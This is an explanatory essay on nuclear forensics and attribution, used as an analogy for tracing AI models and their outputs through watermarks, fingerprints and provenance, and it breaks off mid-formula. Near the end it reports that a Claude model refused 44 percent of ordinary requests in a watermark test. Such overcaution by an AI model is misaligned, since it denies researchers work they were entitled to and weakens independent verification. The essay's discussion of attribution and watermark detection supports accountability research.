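# Nuclear forensics and attribution as an analogy for tracing AI models and their misuse

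## How nuclear forensics traces material to its source

Nuclear forensics is the laboratory analysis of nuclear material, or of debris from a nuclear explosion, to learn its origin and history. Some writers propose a similar method for artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether investigators could trace an AI model's misuse as they trace stolen uranium.

Nuclear forensics began in the Cold War, when weapons laboratories analysed fallout from foreign tests. They usually knew whose test it was and wanted to learn about the bomb. In the early 1990s, smuggled uranium and plutonium started to turn up in Europe, and police had material whose origin nobody knew. *Nuclear Forensics* (Keegan, Kristo and colleagues, 2016) reports that by the end of 2013 the database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, held 2,477 confirmed incidents.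 Many were losses or careless disposals of radioactive sources. Only 16 involved unauthorised possession of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, either of which can fuel a bomb. Governments want to stop the leaks behind such cases and hope that the prospect of discovery will deter suppliers.

An investigation has three steps. The laboratory first characterises the sample by determining which elements it contains, in what proportions and in what physical form. Scientists then infer where and how the material originated by comparing the measurements with what they know about mines, reactors and processing plants. The last step, attribution, is the judgement of who is responsible, and it needs police work and intelligence as well as the laboratory's results. Michael Kristo, a chemist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that specialists long used "forensics" and "attribution" interchangeably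 and only later insisted on the difference (Kristo, in *U.S. and Russian Collaboration in the Area of Nuclear Forensics*). The difference matters because the material may have been stolen. A laboratory can then be right about which country made it even though that country's government had no part in the crime.

A small case from Lithuania shows the steps in order. In June 2003 a European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe, Germany, received four uranium fuel pellets, each with one hollowed face and a hole through the middle. Their dimensions and uranium enrichment fitted the RBMK-1500, a Soviet-designed reactor that only the Ignalina power plant in Lithuania was running. The pellets dated from the end of 1990, which was consistent with the suspected manufacturer. The link to a crime came from intelligence that thieves had taken a fuel assembly from Ignalina in 1992, which no measurement of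 the pellets could have revealed.

### Signatures

A signature is a measurable property that points to the process or place that produced a material. In nuclear work, the most useful signatures are isotope ratios. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses. Natural uranium is 0.72 percent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, and uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. Uranium-236 is negligible in ore but forms when uranium sits in a reactor, so finding it in enriched uranium means that the enrichment plant used material recovered from used fuel. This narrows the possible sources to countries that have both enrichment plants and plants that recover uranium from used fuel.

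Sometimes isotopes help trace material by ruling out possible sources. Police in the Australian state of Victoria found two uranium powders in an illegal amphetamine laboratory. Both contained less uranium-235 than natural uranium does, along with traces of uranium-236. Australia has no enrichment plants, so the material had come from abroad.

Plutonium carries more information because reactors make it. Uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays into plutonium-239. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of that plutonium absorbs further neutrons and becomes heavier isotopes. The ratio of plutonium-242 to plutonium-240 therefore indicates how heavily the operator burned the fuel, and the share of plutonium-238 indicates how energetic the neutrons were. For example, workers clearing a waste trench at Hanford, the wartime American plutonium site in Washington State, dug up a safe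 containing a glass bottle of plutonium. Comparing the isotope ratios with a model of reactor operation showed that the plutonium came from the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and had gone to Hanford for the first run of Hanford's separation plant.

Impurities are most useful early in the production chain, before refining removes them. Rare earth elements are especially useful because they are so chemically similar that processing the ore barely changes their proportions. In 2009, Australian police raided a drug laboratory and found a jar of uranium ore concentrate. Its rare earth pattern and its strontium and lead isotopes matched those of Mary Kathleen, a closed mine in Queensland. The jar had once held Vegemite, and its design dated from between 1956 and 1991, which was consistent with that origin. In finished material, the useful impurities are those the factory adds, such as iron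 and chromium from steel tools, or the gallium that metallurgists use to stabilise plutonium.

The size, shape and texture of particles depend on how a plant precipitated, heated and pressed the material, so analysts can use a microscope to distinguish batches with the same chemistry. This evidence is less settled. In the Mary Kathleen case, the grains of the seized powder looked quite different from those in a reference sample from the mine, and the scientists relied on the impurities and isotopes instead. Analysts usually have to weigh conflicting signatures.

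Kristo divides signatures into comparative ones, which are informative only when compared with a sample of known origin, and predictive ones, which scientists can interpret using physics and chemistry alone. The best predictive signature is the fourth kind of evidence, the products of radioactive decay.

### Working out the age

Radioactive atoms decay at a fixed rate into atoms of another element. When a plant purifies plutonium or uranium, it removes these decay products, which then build up again. The "age" of a sample is the time since its last purification.

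Take plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.4 years. (Recent tables put it nearer 14.3, which would change the result below by about two weeks.) Its decay constant λ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life, or 0.0481 per year. Of N atoms present at purification, N·e^(−λt) remain after t years, and the other N·(1 − e^(−λt)) have turned into americium. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the ratio R of americium to plutonium, R = e^(λt) − 1, and solving for the time gives

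t = ln(1 + R)/λ

If a laboratory finds one atom of americium-241 for every two of plutonium-241, then R = 0.5 and t = 0.405/0.0481, or about 8.4 years. The formula leaves out the decay of the americium, whose half-life is over 400 years, but including it would add less than three weeks to the calculated age.

A more serious assumption is that the plant removed all the americium. If some stayed behind, the analyst counts it as if it had grown in afterwards, and the age comes out too high. The error does not fade with time. Suppose that on the day of purification the leftover americium amounted to 5 percent of the plutonium-241: every later measurement would then overstate the age by ln(1.05)/λ, which is about a year. This happens in practice. According to a joint working group of the American Physical Society and AAAS, in *Nuclear Forensics* (2008), the americium clock often gives American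 weapons-grade plutonium a markedly greater age than clocks based on its uranium decay products do. (AAAS is the American Association for the Advancement of Science.)

Analysts therefore use several clocks and check whether they agree. For uranium, the main clock is the growth of thorium-230 from uranium-234. In an exercise run by the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, a network of laboratories, police and regulators, this clock dated two pieces of highly enriched uranium metal to May 2003, when a foundry had cast them. A second clock, based on protactinium, gave 1976, because casting had removed the thorium but left protactinium behind. Used alone, the second clock would have put the casting 27 years too early. Together, the two dates suggested that the metal had been melted more than once, and its impurities supported this.

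### Reference libraries

Analysts can determine a material's age without a comparison sample, but to interpret most other signatures they need a reference library of samples or data of known origin. That library is often the limiting factor.

The 2008 working group tested how well calculation could identify plutonium's source without reference samples. It simulated the plutonium from three types of military production reactor, fixing the share of plutonium-239 at 93.8 percent in each case. Plutonium from the British Calder Hall type, a gas-cooled design that North Korea also used, was distinguishable. The other two types were the American Hanford reactor, which has a graphite core and water cooling, and the NRX, a Canadian heavy-water design that India and Pakistan turned to military use. The isotope ratios of their plutonium were virtually identical. The Russian and Chinese production reactors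 were reportedly near copies of Hanford, so an analyst with a good model but no reference samples could be unable to tell which of several nuclear powers made the plutonium.

Comparing against real samples is more likely to reveal the source than comparing against models. Real samples carry small differences left by each operator's habits, such as how long it left fuel in the reactor before discharging it, and outsiders cannot model these habits because they do not know them. Real samples are needed even more for highly enriched uranium. The working group found that mixing inside the plant largely removes the differences between material from the two main enrichment methods, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge.

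A good library keeps physical samples as well as data, so that scientists can remeasure old material when a new technique appears. Access to the data is a problem. The IAEA holds data on civilian fuel facilities but none on weapons stockpiles. The United States treats the isotopic composition of its highly enriched uranium as unclassified, but Kristo writes that Russia treats its own as a state secret. A distributed system, in which each country keeps its data and answers queries from the others, could partly solve this problem. The European laboratory in Karlsruhe built a shared database of commercial fuel with a Russian institute in roughly this way. Even an incomplete library helps scientists rule out sources, but it is much less useful for showing that a match is unique, since the true source may be one that nobody has sampled.

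### After an explosion

No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, so expectations about tracing one are based on weapons tests, exercises and calculation. The American Physical Society and AAAS group gave these approximate times.

| What investigators would learn | Time after the explosion |
|---|---|
| Whether the explosion was nuclear | An hour or less |
| Whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium | Hours to days |
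| Age, production and history of the material | A week to months |
| Design of the device | Weeks to months |

The evidence is debris from the explosion, which vaporises the device. The vapour condenses on dust that falls back downwind or drifts off in a cloud. The crater would be too radioactive to enter for some time, so crews would gather fallout on the ground and aircraft would sample the cloud. A few hundred billionths of a gram of fission fragments is enough for the chemical analysis. Analysts need more than one sample, however, because some elements condense sooner than others, which skews the mixture at each collection site, and they must correct for this.

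Analysts can use the corrected mixture to work out the size of the explosion, the fuel and its original isotopes, and whether fusion reactions took place. They can then run weapon design codes in reverse to look for a device that would have left such debris, and compare the result with records of past tests. They lose all the evidence that depended on the material staying intact, including grains to examine under a microscope and the jar that held it. They therefore have to rely mostly on isotopes, the type of evidence for which reference libraries matter most.

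Identifying the fuel as plutonium would narrow the list of possible sources more than identifying it as highly enriched uranium. In 2008 the group counted seven countries that had exploded plutonium bombs and six more that had enough reactor-grade plutonium to make one, while over 40 had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon. It also warned that early findings would need revision and that poor access to the site would delay all the results. In the first few days, a government under pressure to act would probably know which material the bomb used but not whose it was.

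### Rousse, Paris and Chisinau

The best-documented tracing effort concerns three seizures of uranium over twelve years. On 29 May 1999, Bulgarian customs officers stopped a man at Rousse. They found a certificate mentioning "U235" in his bag and, inside an air compressor, a lead cylinder holding a glass ampoule with about 4 grams of black powder. In July 2001, French police found a similar cylinder and half a gram of powder in a vehicle in Paris. In June 2011, police in Chisinau, Moldova, arrested a group trying to sell an undercover buyer 4.4 grams, also in an ampoule inside a lead cylinder.

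Livermore analysed the Rousse powder, and the French atomic energy commission analysed the Paris powder. Keegan and colleagues compared the results. The uranium figures are percentages of atoms.

| | Rousse | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | 1.176 ± 0.004 | 1.17 ± 0.02 |
| Uranium-235 | 72.69 ± 0.03 | 72.57 ± 0.86 |
| Uranium-236 | 12.13 ± 0.02 | 12.15 ± 0.14 |
| Uranium-238 | 14.00 ± 0.03 | 14.11 ± 0.08 |
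| Plutonium, parts per billion of uranium | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Last purification | November 1993 ± 50 days | November 1994 ± 100 days |

Uranium with 12 percent uranium-236 is very unusual. It implies fuel that started out highly enriched and spent a long time in a reactor before a reprocessing plant recovered it. Two samples with this composition almost certainly share a source. The dates, a year apart, suggest separate batches, though a little thorium left in the Rousse batch would also make it look older than it was.

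The Chisinau powder took longer to analyze, with laboratory results published in 2019. Scientists recovered about 390 billionths of a gram of uranium from a scrap of paper that had touched the powder. The uranium was 72.5 percent uranium-235 by weight, which matches the Rousse figure when that is converted from atoms to weight. It was last purified in December 1992, give or take a year. That date is compatible with the Rousse sample but too early for the Paris one, so the three samples probably came from one stock, perhaps from more than one batch.

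The packaging gave some hints about which stock the material came from. David Smith of Livermore reports that the yellow wax in the Rousse cylinder contained a barium chromate pigment rarely used in North America, that the wood fibres in the paper label came from trees not native there, and that the isotopes in the lead did not match American ores (Smith, in *Chemical and Isotopic Signatures for Transboundary Nuclear Source and Route Attribution*). This is stronger evidence against an American source than for any other. In France, an expert report to the investigating judge went further and called the Paris uranium "of Russian origin" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Uranium haul could have made bomb*).

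The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, made the most specific claim in 2015. US officials had told its reporters that the isotopes and other evidence pointed to the Mayak plant at Ozersk in the Urals, which had made fuel for the first Soviet warheads. Livermore compares such samples with a classified library. Livermore scientists also write in a textbook that the Rousse ampoule resembled the ones Russian plants use to store samples from each production run. If it was one of these, a thief could have taken a few from a shelf at a time when some Russian nuclear sites were not paying their guards and had no computerised inventory.

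Between 2004 and 2006, the Bochvar Institute in Moscow analysed about half a gram of the Rousse powder under contract to Livermore. It confirmed the American measurements and found a minor aluminium-bearing component that the Americans had missed. It agreed that the uranium was reprocessed and probably intended for research reactor fuel, but it did not accept the American view of its origin, holding that any nuclear state with the right facilities could have made it. Outsiders cannot easily refute this, because the comparison samples that might settle the question are Russian and secret. Later official replies were blunter. A deputy head of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, told the newsroom that a stolen cache was "a question out of spy plots".

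The evidence gets weaker at each step from the seizures back to the source. The link between the three seizures is strong and rests largely on published numbers. The link to Russia is plausible, and the link to Mayak depends on unnamed officials and a library that outsiders cannot inspect. By 2015 investigators had made almost no further progress. Courts in three countries had dealt with seven people, all thought to be minor figures, and the man whom Moldovan police called the ringleader was believed to have fled to Russia. The sellers in Paris had spoken of 30 kilograms, and the Moldovan police in Chisinau of 10. Investigators did not know whether any such cache existed, who had taken it or who held it.

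### The Ebisawa case

In a recent prosecution, by contrast, the courts reached a culprit without any public finding about the material's source. In March 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese national, to 20 years in prison for trafficking nuclear material from Burma (Myanmar) and for drugs and weapons offences. The Drug Enforcement Administration had investigated him since 2019. Its *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how he tried to sell uranium and plutonium to an Iranian general invented by its undercover agent.

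The nuclear evidence consisted of two plastic containers of yellow powder, which Thai authorities helped to seize in 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Japanese Yakuza Leader Pleads Guilty to Nuclear Materials Trafficking*, issued in January 2025, states that an American forensic laboratory found "detectable quantities" of uranium, thorium and plutonium in both, and that the plutonium was weapons-grade. "Weapons-grade" describes the isotopes, not the amount, as Robert Kelley, a veteran of the American weapons programme, pointed out in an interview with Trimmer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He argued that nobody can tell from the official wording whether the powder held a significant quantity of plutonium or only stray particles of the fallout that old weapons tests left all over the world.

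It is not publicly known who made the plutonium. Ebisawa's associates said the material came from the leader of an ethnic insurgent group in Burma. The Lowy Institute's *Myanmar's impossible plutonium puzzle* points out that the country has uranium deposits but no known reactor to turn uranium into plutonium, let alone one in rebel hands. Journalists who looked for a source proved nothing, and the Western experts they consulted did not know where the material came from. The American laboratory may know more than the government has released. The prosecution did not need to identify the source, because an undercover agent had negotiated the sale and the defendant pleaded guilty.

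## How tracing is meant to deter

Governments pay for nuclear forensics partly for an effect it might have before any crime takes place. Deterrence by attribution means discouraging an act by making it likely that investigators will identify those behind it and that someone will punish them. In October 2006, as the Arms Control Association's *Before the Day After* recounts, President George W. Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for the consequences of any transfer of nuclear weapons or material. The reasoning behind such a warning has five premises:

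1. A nuclear terrorist needs material that some state holds.
2. Investigators can trace the material to that state with enough confidence, and soon enough, for a government to act on the result.
3. The state's leaders believe this.
4. The threat to punish them is credible.
5. The state can control what leaves its stores.

Few people dispute that the nuclear material in a terrorist bomb would come from a state. Robert Litwak argues in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that terrorists cannot enrich uranium or run a reactor, so a group that bought, stole or built a bomb would depend on a state for the weapon or its fuel. But the state that made the material may not be the one that lost it. Many countries hold material that others produced, so some specialists want forensics to identify the "last legal owner" as well as the producer.

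Tracing deters some potential participants in an attack much more than others. Terrorists may welcome death and hold no territory that a victim could strike, so governments mostly try to stop them by keeping material out of their reach. Specialists hired to build the device have more to lose, but a laboratory could at most judge their skill from the debris, not identify them. Middlemen have more reason to fear an undercover buyer, like the one the sellers in Chisinau dealt with, than a laboratory. Tracing works best against a state that supplies the material, because it has territory, leaders who want to stay in power, and factories that leave signatures in what they make. Deterring supplier states would stop everyone else indirectly, by leaving them with nothing to buy.

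### The Libyan uranium

A dispute in 2005 shows how hard it can be to identify the state that nuclear material came from, even when the material is intact. After giving up its weapons programme in December 2003, Libya handed the United States 1.87 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. CBS News reported that investigators first thought it came from Pakistan, the home of A.Q. Khan, the scientist whose smuggling network had supplied Libya.

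In February 2005, American officials told reporters that the source of the uranium was North Korea. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, pointed out in *North Korea Sold UF6 to Libya* (2005) that two newspapers gave different scientific grounds for this. The New York Times quoted an official who put the certainty at "90 percent or better". Analysts had no North Korean sample, so they compared the uranium with samples from other countries, found no match and settled on North Korea by elimination. The Washington Post reported instead that the containers carried traces of plutonium from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site.

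Ruling out some sources is limited evidence against a remaining suspect, because it also makes the other remaining sources more likely. Suppose an analyst initially gives North Korea a 30 percent chance of being the source, the sampled countries a combined 60 percent, and unsampled sources elsewhere 10 percent. If tests rule out every sampled country, North Korea's chance rises to 30/40, or 75 percent. But the chance that the material came from another unsampled source also rises, from 10 to 25 percent, because the tests did not distinguish between North Korea and those sources.

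Wolfsthal's *Not So Fast* (2005) lists what the analysts might have missed. The ore could have come from a mine that nobody had sampled, or North Korea could have exported ore that Pakistan then converted. The analysts had relied on the share of uranium-234, which can vary a lot within one mine, so even ore from a sampled mine might not have matched. The plutonium could have rubbed off other equipment, or the containers might only have passed through North Korea. The IAEA tried to reproduce the American result and found the evidence inconclusive, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Did the Bush Administration Lie to Allies about North Korea?* (2005).

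In March, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fox News, two officials said that North Korea had supplied the material to Pakistan, which had then sold it to Libya. The United States had no evidence that North Korea knew of the resale. American briefers had left out Pakistan's role when they presented the case to Asian allies, who became more doubtful as they learned of it. The White House maintained that its account had been accurate.

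The IAEA returned to the question in 2011 and concluded that all three cylinders had been in North Korea before they reached Libya. It found that the uranium in the large cylinder "very likely" originated in North Korea, while the uranium in the two small ones did not (quoted by the Foreign Policy Association). The American analysts were probably right about the large cylinder, but that did not settle who had supplied Libya. A government that retaliated based on the February briefings could have punished North Korea for what was actually a sale to Pakistan.

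These investigators also had more than a year and the recipient's cooperation. After an explosion, results that take weeks would come too late for leaders under pressure to respond, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*. Dunlop and Smith, in *Who Did It?*, see some good in the delay because it gives leaders a legitimate reason to hold off on a catastrophic reaction. That may be true, but it helps crisis management more than deterrence.

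### A short list of suspects

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think this whole discussion puts too much weight on the laboratory. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, studied conventional terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2008 and asked how often anyone had identified the group responsible. The rate rose with the number of deaths:

| Attacks | Share traced to a group |
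|---|---|
| Worldwide, 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
| Worldwide, more than 100 deaths | 73% |
| On the territory of the United States or a major ally, 10 or more deaths | 97% |

Lieber and Press explain in *The Sham of All Fears* that the last figure represents 36 attacks out of 37. Two more failures would have lowered it to 92 percent, which would not weaken their argument much. It matters more that both headline rates concern the terrorist group and not the state behind it.

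Lieber and Press argue that a terrorist group can be traced to a state because few countries sponsor terrorists and most sponsored groups have only one or two patrons. A government would also entrust a bomb only to a group it knew well, which makes the link easier to spot. By their count, Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. Investigators would identify the group through intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies, then trace the group to the state. This approach doesn't require a reference library, but it does depend on the number of possible sponsors staying small, and a count from 2013 is a poor guide to which states will have both material and terrorist clients in later decades.

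Readers of their summary fairly objected that researchers can record a group as responsible on evidence too weak to justify a devastating war, and that some attributions may rest on the group's own claim. Press replied that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed responsibility.

Other critics accept the argument but doubt its importance. *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) agrees that no sane government would hand over a bomb, but considers theft more likely. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, is also mostly favourable, but points out that the supplier might be an individual such as Khan. People who buy from a thief may have no history with the state he robbed. The list of sponsors would then be of little use,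 and investigators would need laboratory analysis after all.

### Belief

Tracing deters only leaders who expect to be found out, however good the investigators are. Lieber and Press therefore want American officials to stop lamenting the gaps in nuclear forensics, since such talk could tempt an enemy to try an anonymous attack. Officials are also limited in how far they can advertise the capability, because most of the evidence for it is secret. The warning to North Korea was a partial exception. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House reportedly made it in public because the United States could draw on the IAEA's collection of North Korean material.

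Bluffing may sometimes deter an attacker. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who can advertise its power to retaliate but cannot prove it, and finds that noisy signals deter the attacker in some equilibria. But a government that overstates its evidence, as American officials seem to have done over Libya, makes its next accusation harder to believe, including for allies whose support it would need. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Levi, a physicist and security scholar, recommended that the United States and North Korea's neighbours agree in advance on how they would decide whether North Korea was the source of material used in an attack.

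### Transfer, theft and negligence

The threat to punish is most credible against a government that deliberately arms terrorists. Under American policy in 2018, a terrorist nuclear attack could justify "the ultimate form of retaliation", meaning nuclear weapons. Press argues that no leader would count on blaming a rogue officer, because he would be staking his life and regime on the mercy of an enemy who had just lost a city and traced the bomb to him. This is persuasive for a planned transfer, but it doesn't help decide how to respond when an officer really did act alone.

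Theft is harder to deter than deliberate transfer by a government, and Litwak (2011) judges leakage from poorly secured sites, mainly in Russia and Pakistan, to be more likely. A threat meant to dissuade a government from transferring material cannot prevent a theft the government doesn't know about.

Robert Gallucci, who negotiated a 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea, proposed "expanded deterrence" in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2006). Under this policy, the United States would threaten retaliation against states that leak nuclear material inadvertently as well as those that transfer it deliberately. The threat is meant to make governments treat security as a matter of survival. A government may not control every guard, but it decides how much to spend on guards, fences and inventories. An essay from the Hoover Institution also defends the idea on moral grounds, arguing that a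 state guilty of "willful inaction" in the face of a catastrophic threat should not escape the consequences.

Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) treats authorised transfers and security breaches as separate problems. It aims to discourage governments from handing material over in the first case, and to encourage them to guard it better in the second. The distinction matters because a US threat of war against Russia over stolen material would be hard to believe when Russia could destroy the United States in reply. A believable threat might do harm, since it would give a government that had just lost material a reason to hide the loss when an early warning could save a city. Such a government might also refuse foreign help with security for fear of exposing its weaknesses.

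Yet if theft is an excuse, a government that deliberately supplied the material can claim it was stolen. Some policymakers would therefore shift the burden of proof and treat a state that claims theft much like one that handed the material over. That would again risk punishing a state that had tried in good faith to protect its stocks. American officials have mostly left the matter vague. Litwak, writing for the Wilson Center, notes that the phrase "fully accountable" does not commit the United States to retaliate against the country of origin.

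A milder policy looks more workable. *Before the Day After*, by Daniel Chivers and others, proposes using forensics on seized material to find leaks before anyone builds a bomb. A state whose material turned up on the black market would go on a watch list and might pay a fine, and grave cases would go to the UN Security Council. Governments could impose these penalties without starting a war, so the threat would be easier to believe. The policy would still need cooperation from the states with the most to hide, and the paper predicts that they would resist.

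### Suspicion and the other suspects

So far the argument has treated each supplier on its own. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show why that can mislead. Their model, built with cyberattacks in mind, has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to strike. The defender's signal may point to the wrong attacker or be a false alarm, and an attack may produce no signal at all. She retaliates against a suspect when her benefit from punishing the guilty party outweighs her expected loss from hitting an innocent one.

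If suffering retaliation costs an attacker 1, he strikes only when his gain exceeds

x = Σ (p_s − q_s) · r_s

Here p_s is the probability of signal s if he attacks, q_s is its probability if nobody attacks, and r_s is the probability that the defender retaliates against him after seeing it. The sum runs over all the signals. The *extra* risk of punishment that an attack brings is what deters him, so a state that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks has less reason to hold back.

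If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more after any attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues see this in the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to hide behind North Korea, which everyone already suspected. The short list of sponsors has a similar weakness. If everyone expects a terrorist's bomb to come from Pakistan, a supplier not on the list can hide behind Pakistan.

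In this model, better attribution can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms strengthens it. So does detecting more attacks, provided that the defender correctly identifies who carried out the newly detected ones or that detection has no effect on identification. Missing an attack also strengthens deterrence if the defender would otherwise have detected it but lacked the confidence to punish the attacker, because such detections make the evidence against everyone else less clear. Detecting more attacks that are especially hard to attribute can therefore weaken deterrence. Refining a signal that was already strong enough to trigger retaliation can also weaken it.

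In a numerical example of the last result, a single attacker gains 1/3 from an attack, and a defender retaliates only if she is at least 50 percent sure that one took place. A warning sign appears in 3/4 of attacks and, falsely, in 1/4 of periods without an attack. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes with probability 1/4, and the defender retaliates after 2/3 of warnings.

Then the defender learns to recognise a clue that proves guilt, but it turns up in only 1/4 of attacks. Another 1/2 produce the old warning without the clue, and the rest go unnoticed as before. Even if punishment always follows the clue, the attacker's expected loss from it is only 1/4, less than his gain of 1/3, so deterrence still depends partly on the ordinary warning. That warning is now weaker evidence of an attack, since a real attack might have left the clue. The defender retaliates after only 1/3 of ordinary warnings,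 and the attacker strikes with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. If the clue turned up in more than 1/3 of attacks, punishment for it would be enough to deter him.

Some of this applies poorly to nuclear terrorism. Nobody would overlook a nuclear explosion in a city, so the main danger is blaming the wrong state. The model also assumes that the defender wants to punish whoever did it, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma over theft. Its advice on threats is still relevant. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender gains by committing in advance to retaliate more after some signals than she would later want to, but that she may do better to promise *less* retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous. She should also aim her threats at the adversaries who respond to them most, who may not be the most hostile ones. A blanket promise to hold every source "fully accountable" neither allows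 for ambiguous evidence nor focuses on those adversaries.

### The American programme

A threat based on tracing needs laboratories that stay ready for an event that may never happen. In the National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), a committee set up at Congress's request found that the American programme improved substantially until the end of 2016 and then lost ground. The Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency cut their funding in 2017 and 2018, as the Trump administration shifted its focus from nuclear terrorism to rivalry with Russia and China. Homeland Security was legally required to coordinate the work, but the committee found that its leaders had "effectively abdicated" that duty. It judged the programme under-resourced in most areas and warned that its capabilities would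 weaken without steady support.

By then, the government had begun to address these problems. A presidential memorandum of 19 January 2021 reassigned responsibilities, and the planned new coordinator was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories. As of April 2021, Congress had not yet changed the law to match, and the five-year plan due in October 2019 had still not appeared. Funding had been a problem for longer. One official had told an earlier committee that "Everyone wants to buy wine by the glass", meaning that agencies would pay for a particular analysis but not for the buildings and staff that made it possible.

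The committee called a robust programme an important element of deterrence, but acknowledged that the effect is hard to quantify because nobody can know which acts the programme prevented. No state is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon. Tracing may have deterred governments from doing so, or none may ever have wanted to.

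## How AI models and their outputs can be traced

Deepesh Chaudhari, a technology policy adviser, wants AI to have its own version of nuclear forensics. His essay, from about 2023, starts with disinformation, where bots post machine-written text and nobody knows which model wrote it. Investigators would trace the text to its model, much as laboratories trace seized uranium to a plant. He would base the effort on the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, ideally with a body like the IAEA leading it. He also expects that telling people who run bots "We have traced this attack back to you. Stop immediately!" would deter them.

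Chaudhari concedes that AI is far easier to obtain than nuclear technology, and that identifying a model does not reveal what its user intended. He also concedes that AI companies would have to adopt tracing measures together, and that the measures would have to be robust enough to protect companies from false accusations. A further difficulty is that his message is addressed to a person or a group, while his method finds a model, which thousands of people may use.

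He had already tried the idea on a small scale. In August and September 2022, he and partners including MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, ran the contest described in *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023). Contestants could query 12 anonymous models, nearly all made by fine-tuning (further training) a public base model. Using only the text each model produced, they had to identify its base model from a list of 11 or say that none matched. Ties went to whoever had sent the fewest queries, since a real investigator would not want the suspect to notice. None of the base models carried a watermark, and nobody had tried to disguise the fine-tuned ones.

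The best of the 13 teams got seven right, and three others got six. Random guessing would have got about one. The organisers' automated method, which compared the first characters of the models' replies, also got six but needed 500,000 queries, whereas the winning team used 1,212.

The top three teams all worked by hand. They asked about the current president or COVID-19 to find out when a model's training data ended, and they tried prompts in Chinese and Indian languages. Two contestants guessed that two of the models were the largest because they were slow to load. Such clues were enough because there were few candidate models and each had public documentation. Merkhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the approach would not scale to many base models and could not positively identify a stolen model when elimination is impossible. The analysts of Libya's uranium had the same problem with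 elimination.

Later work relies on three kinds of evidence. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that a developer adds to a model's output. It points to the developer, or to a user if each user has a separate mark. A fingerprint is a trait that nobody added on purpose, and it points to a model or the model it was derived from. Provenance records, such as signed metadata and account logs, are the most direct way to identify a user.

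### Watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes biasing this choice to watermark the text. Before each pick, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

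Suppose that a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step and that a text of T tokens contains g green ones. Unmarked text should contain about γT, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). The test measures how many standard deviations the count lies above that:

z = (g − γT)/√(γ(1−γ)T)

With T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50 (about 7.07), so z is about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. This is strong evidence when testing a single suspicious text, but scanning a million human-written texts would still produce around a dozen false matches. Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 65 percent of the tokens are green in a text of only 50 tokens, z falls to about 2.1, a score that about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach. The mark is also weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in computer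 code.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a Google watermark that uses a key to steer the choice of tokens. Desyatirikov tried to confirm this without the key. A published test, run in ten set-ups, found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says it marks. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's word choices that two unmarked Claude models lacked, but an unmarked open model showed a shift of about the same size. Fable also refused 44 percent of the requests, in a pattern that broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the official result was inconclusive.

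The evidence for a real watermark grew stronger when Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models and one of them developed the same pattern. But a skilled outsider with thousands of queries still could not settle whether the watermark was real. An accusation based on a watermark therefore depends on the company that holds the key, and everyone else has to trust its result or get access to its detector.

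### Naming one user among many

A provider can give each account its own key, so that the watermark identifies the account as well as the provider. Identifying the account generally takes more text than detecting the watermark, because each token supplies only a limited amount of information. Detection requires one yes-or-no answer, however many users there are, while picking out one user in a million requires about 20.

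Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, work out how much text is needed. For a watermark that leaves the model's overall output distribution unchanged, naming one of N users takes roughly

n ≈ ln N / h

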